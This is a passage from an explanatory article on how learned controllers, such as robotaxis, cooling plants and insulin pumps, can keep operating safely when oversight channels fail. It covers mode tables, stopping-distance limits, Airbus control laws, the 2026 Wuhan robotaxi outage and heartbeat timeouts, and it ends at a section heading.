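# Running learned controllers when oversight is degraded: fallback modes, temporary rules, patches and the return to normal

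## What degraded oversight means for a learned controller

A controller is the part of a machine or plant that determines its next action, such as a thermostat or the software that drives a robotaxi. A learned controller is trained on data to map measurements to actions, a mapping that an engineer would have written by hand in older designs. Operators normally have ways to monitor and correct a controller, such as sensors, alarms, logs, independent checks and human supervisors. Oversight is degraded when one or more of these is missing, late, overloaded or wrong while the controller must keep operating.

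Oversight could be degraded long before machine learning. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes how air traffic control has long had to plan for this. Many organisations have basic backups for when the main systems become unusable, with just enough function to land every aircraft safely and soon. Different procedures then apply, and supervising the human controllers becomes harder.

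### The control loop and what is learned in it

Every controller repeats a loop of measuring, deciding and acting. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an early large example at Google. Every five minutes, the system took a snapshot from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted energy use and temperature under different combinations of settings. The system chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use among those that met its safety constraints and sent it to the data centre, where a local control system checked it again before acting.

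In that system, only the prediction was learned, and people wrote the constraints. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore does not count it as confirmed reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) without a public primary source that shows more than predictive control.

Other systems put the learned part elsewhere in the loop. In two commercial buildings that the same survey covers, the learner only tunes the targets of a trusted rule-based controller. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel cooling system in which a learned agent directly outputs a position for each chilled-water valve, from 0 to 100 per cent, every five minutes. So far the agent has run only in shadow mode, where its outputs are logged and the building's existing controller still operates the valves.

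Learned components make up most of a robotaxi's control loop. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one learned component fuses camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data, a second interprets rare scenes, and a third predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. A separate onboard layer then verifies that path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this layer as AI-based too, so a learned component can also be part of the oversight.

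### Oversight channels and how they degrade

An oversight channel is any means of watching or correcting the controller. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms for the cooling system. Some are oversight channels: continuous monitoring against the constraints, the double check of each action, constant communication between cloud and plant, and a human override that always takes precedence. Others, such as the backup set of hand-written rules, are used after a channel has detected a problem. Robotaxi fleets add remote assistance, in which people at a distance give a vehicle guidance when it requests help but don't steer it. All of these channels depend on ordinary things such as a power supply, a network link or a staff roster.

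A channel is *lost* when nothing comes through it, as when the cable to a temperature probe breaks and the readings stop. Loss can be harder to notice. In the hotel system, every abnormal path writes to an error log so that an empty file counts as proof of zero errors, but a crashed logger also leaves an empty file.

A channel is *late* when its signal arrives after the moment it was meant for. For example, a remote assistant clears a car to cross a junction, but the answer reaches the car after a cyclist has ridden into its path. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of learned systems that act through physical hardware, warns against relying on average delay, because a numerically correct command can be unsafe if it is executed too late. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' rules, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, require the safety case for a driverless vehicle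 to give both the average and the maximum delay between the vehicle and the remote assistant. California adopted its new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026).

An *overloaded* channel still works but receives more than it can handle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten remote assistants each need thirty seconds per question, so together they can answer twenty a minute. If thirty a minute come in, the queue grows by ten every minute, and after fifteen minutes a new question waits seven and a half minutes. Overload therefore usually shows up as lateness, but it needs a different remedy, since a faster network would not shorten this queue.

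A channel is *wrong* when it delivers false information on time. For example, a temperature probe that has drifted reads two degrees low, so the plant looks cooler than it is. The survey treats such gradual faults as particularly difficult because the readings stay plausible while the safety margin shrinks. A second sensor helps only if it does not share the first one's clock, calibration or power supply.

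A human supervisor can also be a wrong channel. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes how people's attention fades when they watch a reliable system for long, and how supervisors come to accept automated decisions that plainly contradict common sense. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which draws on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, describes how control systems can become inadequate before any failure occurs. The process changes but the supervisor's understanding of it does not, and such weaknesses accumulate until an event exposes several at once. A wrong channel is probably the most dangerous of the four conditions, since the other three usually leave a gap that somebody can see.

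### How a learned controller differs from a hand-written one

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a short hand-written controller that aims to hold a building at 22°C. It raises its setting by 0.5°C when the measured temperature is 21.2°C or below, lowers it by 0.5°C at 22.8°C or above, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Anyone can work out from these rules what the controller will do in conditions nobody foresaw, including how it will fail. For example, if the sensor sticks at 20°C, the controller keeps raising the setting at every step until something else stops it.

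A learned controller gives no such assurance, because it is competent only in roughly the conditions its training data covers. Ali and colleagues had this problem with the first version of their valve agent. They were not permitted to experiment on a working hotel, so they used the building's logs to build a simulator, which predicted what would happen next from the seven most similar recorded moments. In those logs the valves were open when rooms were hot, because the old controller had opened them to cool the rooms. For some units the simulator reproduced this correlation but failed to capture the cooling effect of opening the valve. The agent also chose actions that the logs did not cover, and every remedy that worked brought it back towards the recorded data.

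Data are likely to be scarcest for degraded operation. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that datasets made up mostly of successful demonstrations may omit hazards, near misses, interventions and recoveries. Simulation can fill some of the gap, and Waymo relies on it heavily, but a simulator covers only what its builders have modeled.

Nobody can read a learned controller's logic from its parameters, either. The forecasting model in the hotel system is tiny by current standards, with about 14,000 parameters per group of equipment, but none of them corresponds to a rule like "above 22.8°C, lower the setting". Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that opaque, data-driven behaviour undermines assumptions software engineers normally rely on, including explicit specifications and traceable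 execution. Waymo gives a similar reason for adding its validation layer, saying it is hard to understand how a system that goes straight from pixels to steering makes decisions. This is the company's own explanation of a design choice, and it includes no measurement of how well the layer works.

The contrast is partly one of degree, because few people can hold a large hand-written plant program in their heads, but an engineer can still find the line that produced a given decision. Engineers usually put a learned controller's limits outside the learned part. This is the idea behind runtime assurance, where a monitor can hand control to a simple verified backup. In the hotel system, a fixed clamp lets a valve command move by at most ten percentage points per five-minute cycle. Going from closed to fully open therefore takes about fifty minutes whatever the network outputs, and the clamp slows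 correct responses as much as mistaken ones.

Correcting a learned controller can also have wider effects than correcting a thermostat. Raising the thermostat's upper threshold from 22.8°C to 23.0°C affects only readings between those two values, but retraining adjusts weights that many situations share. The hotel system uses one set of weights for every unit of every type, so a correction prompted by a bedroom fan unit could alter the command to the lobby's air handler. The design guards against this by keeping the learner's actions close to those of the current policy through up to 10,000 updates a night, having an evaluator score each candidate on data from Sundays kept out of training, and letting staff restore the old version by copying a file.

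These guards do not establish whether earlier safety evidence is still valid. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes a log that links each hazard to its evidence, so that operators can see which safety claims depend on the learned policy and may need new evidence when the policy changes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* identifies an open research problem in how to determine efficiently which behaviours a change has affected.

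### The basic terms

The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions an automated system is designed to operate in. The California DMV's examples are the environment, the time of day, and road and traffic features, all of which are outside the vehicle. The examples don't include the state of the remote-assistance desk, although the definition leaves the list open. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* says a developer has to show that the vehicle is safe within its domain, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. The same requirements make sense when the condition that no longer holds is a working oversight channel.

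That safe state is the *minimal risk condition*. For road vehicles, California defines it as a "stable, stopped condition". Stopping does not suit every machine, because a balancing robot would fall over and a robot arm may be holding something heavy or hot. *Physical AI* (2026) also requires that entering any degraded mode not create a new physical hazard, so the machine may first have to put down its load or reach a stable position. The term is therefore more useful in its wider sense, the state that carries the least risk in the circumstances.

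Even for cars, stopping is not automatically safe. In an April 2026 proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the standards body SAE notes that a draft United Nations regulation on automated driving does not require a report when a vehicle reaches a "mitigated risk condition" in an unsafe place. The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026, and it counts as adopted after six months unless more than one-fifth of the parties object.

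A *temporary rule* is an authorised, time-limited departure from normal operating rules, such as a speed cap that lasts until Friday. A *patch* is a change to an in-service controller, its inputs or its limits, such as a new model file.

Faults, rules and patches can combine into an *unplanned mode*, an operating state that nobody designed or tested. Suppose a cooling plant loses a chiller, and its manager allows higher room temperatures for a week. Two days later a temperature probe fails, and a patch fills in its readings from the pattern of previous days. Each step is reasonable, but nobody has tested the looser limit with estimated temperatures, and the estimates are based on days before the chiller failed.

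Each fault, rule or patch that can be present or absent doubles the number of possible combinations, so nine of them give 512. People may also lose track of which mode is active. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* defines a mode-confusion error as a command that suits the mode the user believes is active when the robot is in a different one.

### Emergencies and failures of oversight

California's rules define an emergency as a sudden and unexpected event that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. A failure of oversight is a breakdown in the arrangements around the controller, and either can occur without the other. For example, a wildfire may close half a city's roads while every sensor, link and supervisor works normally, or the remote-assistance link may drop when nothing else is wrong.

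One event can cause both an emergency and a failure of oversight. The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 darkened traffic signals, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that it also produced a backlog of vehicles' requests for remote confirmation. Simple estimates of risk that treat the two as independent can therefore be far too low. If emergencies and failures of oversight each occur on one day in 100 and are independent, they coincide on one day in 10,000. If half of all emergencies also knock out oversight, they coincide on at least one day in 200, fifty times as often.

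### Rules that tighten and rules that loosen

Temporary rules in an emergency can tighten or loosen restrictions, and California's definitions contain an example of each. When emergency officials designate an *avoidance area*, the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave it or stay out. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that the state's motor vehicle department can also limit fleet size, locations, speed or weather conditions when public safety requires it. An *alternate route* loosens restrictions by allowing the highway patrol, the state transport department or a local authority to send large vehicles along roads that are normally illegal for them, but only while the incident or closure lasts.

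Tightening and loosening rules carry different risks for a learned controller. A tightening rule usually keeps the controller within conditions for which test evidence already exists, but this is not guaranteed. A car held to 25 miles per hour on a fast motorway, for example, is a hazard. A loosening rule can take the controller into situations that its training and tests left out, perhaps because the behaviour was forbidden. For example, a controller given permission to cross a solid line to get around a fire engine may never have practised doing so.

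Before anything goes wrong, the operator sets what the controller may do at each level of oversight. When a channel fails, a person or an automated system has to detect the failure, and automatic limits have to hold until people can respond. People then introduce a temporary rule and, if the fault requires it, a patch. The controller runs under the rule while its operators watch and learn, until they can return it to normal operation. According to *Physical AI*, that return should require evidence that the cause of the degradation has gone. Testing the whole arrangement comes last in this order, though a prudent operator does much of it before the first real failure.

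## Setting what the controller may do at each level of oversight

A mode table lists what a controller may still do when an oversight channel is missing. Each row covers one missing channel and gives the permitted operation, the limits on it and the fallback if the situation gets worse. Operators have to write the table before anything fails, partly because the missing channel may be the people who would otherwise decide what the controller can do.

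### Building a mode table

Deciding what a controller may do starts with what the machine must be able to do. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) sets out a formal method for driverless cars. The designer lists the capabilities the car must have in each operating condition, such as rain or darkness, then chooses a policy for each fault: normal driving, degraded driving, or a manoeuvre that only brings the car to a safe stop. The policy determines which capabilities must survive the fault, and each of these gets a minimum score between 0 and 1. A design fails if any required capability falls below its minimum, however much money it saves.

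Suppose a car's camera scores 0.7 for seeing ahead by day, its lidar 0.8 and its radar 0.5 (the scores are invented). Ferreira and Fallahi combine sensors by multiplying each score's shortfall from 1 and subtracting the product from 1, so the three together score 1 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.97. Without the lidar, the score is 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. At night the camera might score only 0.28, which lowers the score without lidar to 1 − 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.64. (The full method also rescales these figures against the original design.) If degraded driving requires 0.8, a car that loses its lidar may continue by day but must stop at night, so the table needs separate rows for lidar loss by day and by night.

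The formula is an engineering rule of thumb, and Ferreira and Fallahi warn against reading it as a probability. It overrates sensors that fail together. A separate check covers direction, since a car can have good sensing overall but none on its left side. They tried the method only on a made-up vehicle with illustrative thresholds, so it helps organise the decisions but gives no evidence about where real thresholds should lie.

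A car that only has to stop after a fault needs less working hardware than one that has to keep driving. Designers therefore need to draft the mode table while they can still change the hardware.

A robotaxi operator's table might begin as follows. The entries are invented, and the speed limit comes from a calculation further down.

| What is missing | Operation still permitted | Limits | Fallback if things get worse |
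| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half of the forward detection range | Trips on slower roads | 12 m/s (43 km/h), no motorways | Leave the traffic lane and stop |
| Link to remote assistance | Finishing the current trip | Only streets the car can handle without help | Leave the traffic lane and stop |
| Remote assistants overloaded | Trips that avoid known trouble spots | Fewer cars in service until waiting times fall | Treat the link as lost |
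| Independent check on the planned path | Reaching a stop | Low speed, backup controller in charge | Stop in lane with hazard lights on |
| Event log | Finishing the current trip | No new trips, no software changes | Return to the depot |

The last row is strict, even though a car drives just as well without a log, because after a crash nobody could reconstruct what the car had seen or done. The operator then couldn't tell whether the rest of the fleet had the same problem.

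The table can't have a row for every combination of faults. When faults occur together, an operator could apply the strictest limit from each row involved, and go straight to the fallback if nobody has tested that combination. This fails when the fallback in one row depends on a channel that is missing in another. For example, a car that loses its remote link can still leave the traffic lane, but not if it has also lost the rear sensors it needs to detect what is beside and behind it. The table therefore has to list the channels that each fallback needs.

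### Restricted operational domains

Colwell and co-authors (2018) named the conditions in which a damaged vehicle may still operate the "restricted operational domain". *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a subset of the operational design domain that depends on what the vehicle can still do. In Colwell and co-authors' example, a sensor failure shortens the vehicle's detection range. The vehicle can no longer operate in its full domain, but it can still drive and may finish its trip.

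This can be written as a formula. Let D be the full domain, C(x) the capabilities that driving in condition x requires, and K the capabilities the vehicle has left. The restricted domain is then

{x ∈ D : C(x) ⊆ K}

which means every condition in D whose requirements the vehicle can still meet. Losing a capability can only shrink this set or leave it unchanged. A car that loses its long-range radar, for instance, may have to give up motorways but keep residential streets.

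According to Brettin and colleagues, Koopman and co-authors proposed something similar for fully working vehicles. They divide the domain into small parts, each with its own driving behaviour, such as slower and more careful driving on ice. An operator who has already done this has less work to do on the mode table, because a degraded mode can often reuse limits that engineers have tested for one of these parts.

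### Turning detection range into a speed limit

Few capabilities disappear completely, and a lower speed can often keep a road in the restricted domain. A car has to be able to stop within the distance it can see. Let v be its speed, t the delay before the brakes take hold, a the braking deceleration and R the detection range. The condition is

v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ R

because the car covers v·t before it starts to brake and v²/(2a) while braking. Solving for the speed gives

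v ≤ −a·t + √(a²t² + 2aR)

With a delay of 1 s and braking at 4 m/s², a detection range of 60 m permits a speed of −4 + √496, or about 18.3 m/s (66 km/h). A range of 30 m permits −4 + √256 = 12 m/s (43 km/h). Halving the range cuts the permitted speed by only about a third because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

The same formula shows that when faults combine, the strictest of their separate limits can still be too high. At a range of 30 m, a slow computer that doubles the delay to 2 s lowers the limit from 12 to 9.4 m/s, and a wet road that halves the braking to 2 m/s² lowers it to 9.1 m/s. A car with both problems would need about 39 m to stop from 9.1 m/s, so its limit is 7.7 m/s. Where limits interact like this, the mode table should hold the formula instead of a list of fixed speeds.

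The calculation assumes that the obstacle is stationary. If a moped is approaching at 10 m/s and does not brake, the car's maximum speed at a range of 60 m falls from 18.3 to 10.4 m/s for it to have stopped by the time they meet. The formula also does not account for traffic behind the car. If the permitted speed is far below that of other drivers, it is safer for the table to bar the car from that road.

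### Remote operation and the need for a fallback on board

Remote help can get a car through situations outside its restricted domain, but only while the connection lasts. When a car reaches roadworks that it can't handle, a remote assistant can advise it, or a remote driver can steer and brake it directly. Brettin and colleagues examine what happens if the connection fails halfway through the roadworks. The remote operator can no longer control the car, and nobody can count on the automated driving system to stop it safely, because its designers left roadworks out of its domain.

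A better connection would make this rarer but wouldn't solve it, because even redundant links depend on masts and network traffic that the operator does not control. Brettin and colleagues therefore propose allowing remote operation only where the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition without a connection. In the notation above, a condition stays in the permitted set only if the vehicle can drive in it, with remote help if necessary, and can also stop safely from it on its own.

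They illustrate this with a motorway limited to 80 km/h. The automated system drives in dry weather. In rain, a remote operator takes over, though the vehicle can still bring itself to a low-risk stop. Neither can handle snow, so a regulator might allow the car on that road in summer but not in winter.

Colwell and co-authors work out the limits within which the vehicle can still operate from the parts that still work. Brettin and colleagues instead use the fallback to set the limits of normal operation, so that the vehicle never enters conditions where one further failure would leave it without a safe way to stop.

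The drawback is that remote operators can no longer help a car out of every situation it fails to understand, and that help is much of their appeal. The onboard fallback also has to work in conditions that were too hard for the main system. Brettin and colleagues concede that such a fallback is itself a Level 4 system, one with no human ready to take over. To the objection that a company able to build it could extend the main system instead, they reply that a system that only has to stop safely may be easier to develop. That seems plausible, but they leave the fallback's design open and illustrate the concept with a worked example without testing it.

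They do not consider braking in a straight line an adequate substitute. In an earlier study, several of them simulated a remotely driven car losing its connection on an urban road with another car behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the following driver reacted. Under their assumptions, a rear-end collision was likely even when the car braked no harder than a person would. The British Standards Institution's guide to remote operation, BSI Flex 1886, calls a straight-line stop "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios".

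Limits of this kind also need different thresholds for leaving a mode and returning to it. Brettin and colleagues give the example of a domain that ends when the connection delay exceeds 250 milliseconds. If the delay hovers around that figure, the car could switch between modes many times a minute. An operator could prevent this by requiring the delay to stay below, say, 150 milliseconds for a minute before the car returns to the wider mode.

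### Airbus control laws

Airbus airliners have used a fixed sequence of degraded modes since the A320 entered service in 1988. The pilot moves a sidestick, and computers turn that movement into commands to the control surfaces according to rules called a control law. Engineers wrote these rules by hand, but they had to decide, as designers of learned controllers also must, which protections to keep when the data behind them may be wrong.

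In *normal law*, the computers block commands that would take the aircraft outside set limits. On the A320, these limits include a bank angle of 67 degrees, a nose-up angle of 30 degrees and a load of 2.5 times gravity. The computers also keep the pilot from flying far above the aircraft's maximum speed and from stalling, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

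*Alternate law* applies after failures such as the loss of two of the three air data sources. It keeps the load limit but removes the limits on attitude and bank. Depending on the failure, it either removes the hard protections against stalling and overspeed or replaces them with gentler aids that nudge the nose down at low speed and up at high speed.

*Direct law* removes the load limit too. The control surfaces then move in proportion to the sidestick, and the pilot trims the aircraft by hand. The A320 changes from alternate to direct law when the crew lower the landing gear. If all the flight control computers fail, the pilots can still keep the aircraft under control with the trim wheel and rudder pedals while they try to restore a computer.

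The order broadly reflects the measurements each protection depends on. Stall protection needs accurate air data, while the load limit can work from acceleration. A protection that acts on false data can be worse than none. In November 2014, frozen sensors on a Lufthansa A321 from Bilbao made the stall protection push the nose down during normal flight. The crew stopped this by switching off air data units, which put the aircraft into alternate law.

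With fewer protections, more depends on the pilot. In June 2009 ice blocked the speed probes of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft went into alternate law without stall protection. The pilot at the controls kept pulling the nose up until the aircraft stalled. French accident investigators found that the speed readings were wrong for only about a minute. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

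A driverless car can't use this sequence directly, because each step gives more authority to a trained pilot. With nobody at the controls, losing a protection has to mean a narrower operating domain or a simpler controller. The fixed order is still worth copying, as is the practice of showing the crew which law is active and training them to fly in it. Airlines also limit how long they may fly with a given item not working, which is a kind of temporary rule.

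### Choosing the fallback

When a machine reaches the end of what its current mode permits, it can stop in place, move somewhere safer and stop, hold its last command, or continue with less authority. The choice depends mainly on how long the machine can stay in the fallback before it hurts someone or damages something (the *time to harm*) and how long oversight will take to return. A fallback is acceptable if its time to harm exceeds a pessimistic estimate of the return time by some margin.

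The result also depends on what the machine is doing when it loses oversight. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that the same command can have different physical consequences in different states, so knowing the command alone is not enough to judge whether it is safe.

**A car in a fast lane** may be travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). If it holds its steering straight as the road enters a gentle bend with a radius of 1,000 m, it drifts about a metre off course in 1.5 s, well before a remote assistant could answer.

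Stopping in place isn't much better. Braking at 4 m/s², the car takes 7.5 s to stop. Suppose another car follows 30 m behind, and its driver takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes equally hard. The second car hits the first after about 5.8 s, with a speed difference of 6 m/s. Even if that driver reacts quickly enough to avoid the crash, the stationary car stays in the path of fast traffic until somebody moves it.

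A car that can still sense its surroundings should therefore move to the hard shoulder and stop. Where the road has no shoulder, it should continue at reduced speed to the next exit. Stopping in the lane makes sense only when the car can no longer steer or sense its surroundings well enough to do anything else.

**A fixed-wing aircraft** cannot stop in place, and moving somewhere safer means flying to an airport, which can take hours over an ocean. Holding a command works for a while if it is the right one. Pilots who lose their speed readings set a known combination of pitch and engine power, which keeps the aircraft at a safe speed while they look for the fault. Engineers calculated those settings in advance for steady flight. Freezing whatever command was active, perhaps in a steep turn, would be dangerous. The Air France crew would probably have got through the fault if they had held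 steady settings for the minute in which their readings were wrong. If the data don't come back, pilots continue with fewer protections and land.

**A cooling plant** usually has minutes or hours of reserve. Suppose a data centre's servers give off 1 MW of heat, and the plant holds 20 cubic metres of chilled water that can warm by 6°C before the servers overheat. The water can absorb about 500 MJ, which lasts a little over eight minutes if the controller stops the chillers. If the controller instead holds its last command and the heat load then rises by 10 per cent, the water absorbs only the extra 0.1 MW, and the reserve lasts about 83 minutes.

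Holding the last command is a good short-term fallback for a plant with a steady load, but it isn't suitable overnight. Handing over to simple local rules, as Google's cooling system does, is better because the rules respond when the load changes. The rough equivalent of moving somewhere safer is shifting computing work to another site.

An automated insulin pump adjusts its dose every few minutes using readings from a glucose sensor. If the sensor signal is lost while glucose is falling, stopping the pump is right, but only for a short time. A person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin can develop ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood, within hours.

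Holding the last command can be even more dangerous. Suppose the pump was delivering 4 units an hour to correct a high reading after a meal, against a normal background rate of 1 unit. Two hours at that rate would give the wearer 6 units too many. If each unit lowers glucose by 2.5 mmol/L, the excess is enough to lower it by 15 mmol/L, while a normal reading is around 5. The usual fallback is to return to the preset background rate and sound an alarm, so that the wearer can test their blood and replace the sensor. This usually keeps the wearer safe for hours, but for less time if they sleep through the alarm after a large dose.

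A machine can also use these fallbacks in sequence. The cooling plant might hold its last command for ten minutes, then hand over to local rules, and shut servers down if the water still gets too warm. The mode table then needs a time limit for each step as well as the mode to switch to. The latest point at which the controller can safely switch to its backup depends on the recoverable set, which belongs with the automatic limits.

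### The Wuhan outage of 31 March 2026

During an outage in the Chinese city of Wuhan, many cars from Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, stopped in place at once. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that the cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Early the next morning, police said their preliminary finding was a system failure. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓* reports that they also said passengers had left the cars safely, nobody was hurt and the investigation into the cause was continuing.

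Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) attributes the figure of at least 100 cars to a traffic officer in a video published by the news outlet The Paper, not to that statement. Later press figures range from about 80 to more than 100, so only the order of magnitude seems reliable.

Baidu has publicly confirmed very little. Its customer service confirmed that the Wuhan service had stopped taking orders, and staff told some passengers that the network had failed. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that one car also played a recorded message about a "network issue". In September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) noted that Apollo Go had still not disclosed the specific cause or what it had changed.

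Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cause was more likely a breakdown in communication between the cars and the backend than a fault in the driving software. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) cites analysts who suspected either cloud communication or a flaw in the algorithms. By July, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, stated as fact that the cars lost contact with the cloud and followed a minimal-risk strategy of stopping where they were, but it named no source. A lost link fits the messages that passengers received and is probably the best guess, but no published finding confirms it.

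The passengers' experience is better documented. Lu Guanggu told Wang that his car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road, and that a 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. Customer service did not answer his repeated calls. The doors opened, but he stayed inside because traffic was rushing past. Another passenger, quoted by FintecDaily, pressed the SOS button, reached an agent within seconds and walked away. An overloaded help desk would explain this difference, but other faults could too. Wang adds that videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some stationary robotaxis.

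Lu's car eventually pulled off the main carriageway, after the SOS system responded. That suggests it could have done so earlier, unless it needed a restored connection to move. Zhu, too, thought the cars should ideally have been able to pull over instead of stopping in active lanes.

TechNode's analysts suspected that the safe-stop mechanism did not account for how a large-scale failure would affect traffic. This weakness is easy to overlook when writing a mode table for a single car. A car that loses its link cannot detect whether others have lost theirs, so the operator has to judge the lost-link fallback as if the whole fleet would use it at once.

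If a recovery crew needs 20 minutes to clear one stopped car, ten crews need 200 minutes to clear 100, and probably longer in the traffic jams those cars cause. Some of the work also falls on people outside the company. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reports that after the San Francisco power cut, the city's emergency management director, Mary Ellen Carroll, complained that police and rescue workers were becoming "default roadside assistance".

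FintecDaily reports that on 2 April an official at Wuhan's transport bureau promised an investigation into the root cause and said the findings would be made public. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources, reports that three national agencies met officials from cities with robotaxis later that month and called for full self-reviews and closer safety monitoring.

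The same sources said that China had stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles, so companies could not add cars, start new tests or enter new cities. Reuters could not immediately verify the freeze (*China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*), but later reports support it. In July, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that authorisations had resumed, and *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) reported a new test licence in Shenzhen for the self-driving company Momenta.

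Existing fleets kept running outside Wuhan. The fleet of Apollo Go's competitor Pony.ai grew from 1,446 cars at the end of March to 1,975 at the end of June, according to Báo Mới's *Các hãng taxi tự lái Trung Quốc tăng số lượng phương tiện*. That growth could have come from cars with earlier licences or cars abroad, so it doesn't rule out a freeze. A freeze on new licences limits how many more cars can fail together, but it doesn't change the fallback in cars already on the road, so any improvement to that fallback depended on the self-reviews.

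Service in Wuhan itself returned gradually. FintecDaily found users who could book rides in some outer districts in August, although orders in one district got no cars. In late November, 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (2026) reported that Apollo Go was road-testing in one development zone to prepare for a phased return of its commercial pilot. The August rides may therefore have been a limited trial, and it is unclear how much of the service had resumed.

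China also approved a mandatory safety standard for automated driving on 30 July 2026, due to take effect on 1 July 2027. According to 法治日报's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), the standard covers when and how a vehicle must carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre. Drafting began in 2025, so the outage did not prompt the standard. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026) lists a Baidu company among the standard's drafters.

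According to the 凤凰网 article, a clause in the version that the drafters completed in June requires the vehicle to handle the situation with its own onboard system when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. This is close to what Brettin and colleagues propose. If a lost link did stop the cars in Wuhan, the clause addresses the right problem. But a car that parks itself in a live traffic lane is also acting on its own, so the clause will help only if regulators also apply strict limits on where a car may stop.

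## Detecting that oversight is lost, late or overloaded

A mode table helps only if a person or a program identifies which row applies. That is easy when a channel's failure is obvious, but many channels fail without any obvious sign. The usual methods for detecting these failures are old and fairly simple, so engineers can keep them outside the learned part of the controller.

### Heartbeats and timeouts

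A heartbeat is a short message that one part of a system sends at a fixed interval to show that it is still working. The receiver restarts a timer with each message and treats the channel as lost if the timer reaches a set limit, the *timeout*. In a robotaxi fleet, each car needs a timer so that it can change mode, and the control centre needs timers to distinguish one car losing contact in a tunnel from a hundred cars dropping out together, as may have happened in Wuhan.

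A shorter timeout detects a lost link sooner but causes more false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 cars each expect a heartbeat every second, all day, and that the network drops one message in 100 at random. The number of false alarms and the delay in detecting a real loss both depend on how many misses in a row count as a lost link.

| Misses in a row | Longest delay before the alarm | Distance covered at 12 m/s | False alarms across the fleet |
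| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 s | 24 m | About 6,900 a day |
| 3 | 3 s | 36 m | About 69 a day |
| 4 | 4 s | 48 m | About two every three days |
| 5 | 5 s | 60 m | About one every five months |

If messages are lost independently, each extra second of waiting cuts false alarms a hundredfold, which favors waiting for five misses. But real networks tend to drop messages in bursts, for example when a car passes under a bridge. If a message that follows a miss has an even chance of going missing too, each extra second only halves the false alarms.

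False alarms also wear out the people who receive them. If the fleet has ten real link failures a day and 69 false ones, only about one alarm in eight is real, and staff will soon stop hurrying. A staged response helps. The car could slow down after two misses, which causes little disruption if the alarm is false, and leave the traffic lane only after five.

American robotaxi companies seem to have no common standard for these limits. Senator Markey's office (2026) questioned seven of them about remote assistance and found that delays between car and assistant varied. It concluded that each company decides for itself how much delay is unsafe.

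### Age stamps and frozen readings

A heartbeat shows that messages are arriving but not that their contents are fresh. A clogged buffer can deliver ten-minute-old readings at regular intervals. If the sensor attaches the time of measurement to each reading, the receiver can work out the reading's age and reject it if it is too old. A timestamp that the receiver adds on arrival doesn't help, because it makes every reading look new. The two clocks also have to agree, because a sensor clock that is five seconds ahead makes each reading look five seconds newer than it is.

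The age limit depends on how fast the measured quantity can change. If it changes by at most r per second and the controller tolerates an error of e, a reading is usable for e/r seconds. The chilled water in the data centre example warms by 0.012°C per second once the chillers stop. A controller that tolerates an error of 1°C can therefore use a reading for about 83 seconds.

A car should measure the age of a remote assistant's answer from the time the images the assistant looked at were captured. If a cyclist needs four seconds to reach the junction, the car should ignore a "go" based on images five seconds old, even if the answer crossed the network in a tenth of a second.

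An age stamp doesn't reveal a sensor that has frozen internally, because the sensor keeps sending the same value with a new time. Most real measurements jitter a little, so a program can raise an alarm when a reading stays exactly the same for longer than normal.

### The silent alarms of August 2003

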